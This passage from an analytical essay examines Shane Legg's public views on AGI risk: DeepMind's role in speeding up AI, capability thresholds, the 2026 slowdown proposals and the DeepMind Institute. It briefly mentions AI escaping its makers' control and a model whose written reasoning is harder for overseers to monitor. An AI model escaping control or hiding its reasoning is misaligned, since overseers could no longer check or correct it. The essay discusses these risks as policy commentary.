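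Even the Singularity Institute had a small part in this, because Hassabis and Legg got to know Peter Thiel through its 2010 conference. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors and also backed Vicarious.

Legg's reply about ideas in the air works well for single discoveries, which scientists often make independently, but less well for money and belief. Somebody else would probably have combined neural networks with learning from reward within a year or two, but it isn't clear that Google would have bought another small company with no product for hundreds of millions of dollars, or that OpenAI would have existed without that purchase. Small contributions also add up. If ten laboratories each brought AGI forward by three months, each could truthfully say it had only sped things up a bit, but together they would have brought it forward by two and a half years.

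A better defence of DeepMind is that it may have advanced safety more than capabilities. The date of AGI matters less than the gap between AGI and a way to make it safe, so the company helped if it brought AGI forward by a year and a solution to alignment forward by two, and did harm if the figures were reversed. Thousands of people worked on capabilities before 2020 and very few on safety, so a company that employed both kinds of researcher could have been a small part of the first field and a large part of the second. Legg mentioned both the size of the wider field and the difficulty of finding people to work on safety, but didn't combine them into this argument.

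The argument is good but not conclusive. DeepMind has always employed many more people on capabilities than on safety, and some of its safety work, such as learning from human preferences, improved AI products and so added to the race. Nobody has measured either effect. Legg took the risk on everyone's behalf, which makes his "I don't know" uncomfortable, but it is probably the right answer.

### When to slow down

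Patel then asked whether there should be a framework that ties each level of capability to particular safety measures, with a pause or slowdown if developers don't have them in place. Legg called this "a sensible thing to do" but said that "putting concrete things down" was quite hard in practice, and he encouraged people to work on it. He knew that Anthropic had published a framework like this, and said his own company was thinking along similar lines.

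He had left this problem open in 2009, when he didn't say what serious progress was. Developers need a test that reliably shows when a model has reached a dangerous level, but tests often underestimate a model because users later find better ways to get results from it. The threshold therefore has to be set below the dangerous level, and nobody knows how far below. Developers also have to name the safety measures for a kind of system that nobody has built yet, which is the chicken-and-egg problem he described to Kruel.

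A rough threshold can still be worth having. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary, but drivers can obey it and police can enforce it. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a framework that sets thresholds for AI, which are levels of ability in areas such as cyberattacks and biology that call for extra protection. By then Legg seems to have thought that companies shouldn't be left to do this by themselves. He said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that AI would be a very powerful technology and "it can and should be regulated". He didn't say what the regulations should contain.

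In the summer of 2026 several prominent people called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable models. Hassabis was among the first. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he proposed in July that the United States set up a standards body, that companies share new models with it 30 days before launch, and that the laboratories coordinate a slowdown if the body finds major risks. On 12 September, Amodei published a three-part plan to slow the pace of frontier AI. In the first part, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. According to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen*, Hassabis wrote the same day that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

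Legg took a public position four days later in his interview with the Financial Times. CNA reports that he called Amodei's proposal to slow but not pause the release of frontier models "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". According to a longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), he also said that AI was improving "very, very" fast and that people still had to discuss how to carry out a slowdown. Taiwan's TVBS gives a similar account in *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*.

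Legg gave Patel the same answer three years earlier, that the idea is sensible but hard to put into practice. This is less enthusiastic than what Hassabis wrote, and it would be a mistake to infer one man's view from the other's words. Legg doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the July proposal, or on whether a government should be able to order a pause.

It is also not quite clear what he was willing to consider, because reports of his interview describe Amodei's proposal differently. CNA and 凤凰网 write about slowing the release of models, while TVBS writes about slowing their development, as NDTV does in its own account of the plan. A company that delays a release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. Slower releases would protect the public from misuse but do little about the danger of a machine escaping its makers' control.

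His own principle seems to commit him to more than "worth considering". He told the Financial Times that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. Nine months earlier he had called reliable ethical reasoning in AI an unsolved problem, and in September he still gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028. Someone who believes all this should want either much faster progress on safety or slower progress on capabilities. Legg could answer that he meant the controls on today's models, which may be adequate for now, but the reports don't cover this.

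On the same day, he launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google as fellow directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes from the launch essay, which the three men signed. They called this "a critical moment" for building AGI safely and listed the possible loss of control over self-improving systems among their concerns. They wrote in favour of debate and didn't propose a slowdown.

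Legg is the DeepMind Institute's managing editor, and its first essays included a reprint of Hassabis's July proposal and a piece by Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. Shah and Dragan criticised OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They argued that competition weakens companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They also argued that the industry can keep building more capable models if it designs them to be transparent. Legg published the essay, but the Institute says its pieces reflect their writers' ideas and not Google's official view.

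TVBS may have confused Legg with Manyika when it attributed to Legg the view that AI safety can't be a matter for single countries. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes Manyika as saying almost exactly this, and reports Legg saying only that science is international and that researchers everywhere form "a global community".

### What his position may have done to his words

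In 2008 Legg wrote about a machine that would "only probably kill us", and in 2026 he called a slowdown "worth considering". He may be less worried than he was, or he may have learned to talk like an executive of a large company. The difference matters because people cite him as an insider who takes the danger seriously.

Incentives are the most obvious explanation. Legg's career and presumably much of his wealth depend on Google DeepMind, and people find it easy to believe what suits them. But incentives are a weaker reason for a cool response to Amodei than they might seem, because a rule that slows everybody hurts a company less than slowing down alone, and may even help one that is behind its rivals. His other comments that day did Google no harm. He said that Astra doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which makes a rival look slightly worse, but the comment is also consistent with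 the strict test for AGI that he had described since 2023.

To judge whether incentives influence what Legg says, readers can look for statements that would hurt the company. Calling for regulation is weak evidence of independence, because many executives were doing so in general terms by 2025. A better test would come if a Gemini model's reasoning became as hard to read as Astra's. If the Institute then published an essay as critical as Shah and Dragan's, edited by Legg, that would be good evidence that he puts safety ahead of the company's interests. If it published nothing, readers would have reason to discount its criticism of OpenAI.

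If Legg softens his public statements out of tact, he should be blunter in private. The little evidence available fits this, since his private conversations alarmed Lila Ibrahim. Internal emails would show much more. Altman's 2015 message to Musk, which became public only because of a lawsuit, is far more candid than anything the two men said when they announced OpenAI. If a court ever published Legg's messages from the same years, a risk estimate in one of them would be better evidence of his beliefs than another ten interviews.

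If better information changed his mind, he changed it for good reasons. He told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and complained that many pessimists hadn't changed their views in response. He has a point, at least about values. He should be more optimistic only about the problems that researchers have made progress on, and this is mostly the case. He is relaxed about specifying values, but he admits that making a system act on them is unsolved.

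Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had the same information as Legg, is a useful comparison. According to TIME, he used to think Legg's dates were crazy but came round to something like them in 2023. He left Google that May so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and has since put the chance that AI causes human extinction within about thirty years at 10% to 20%. Legg stayed in the industry and has given no figure, which is some evidence that his job keeps him from giving one. But Amodei has given one while running a company, so a senior position doesn't by itself prevent it, and Hinton may simply be more pessimistic than Legg.
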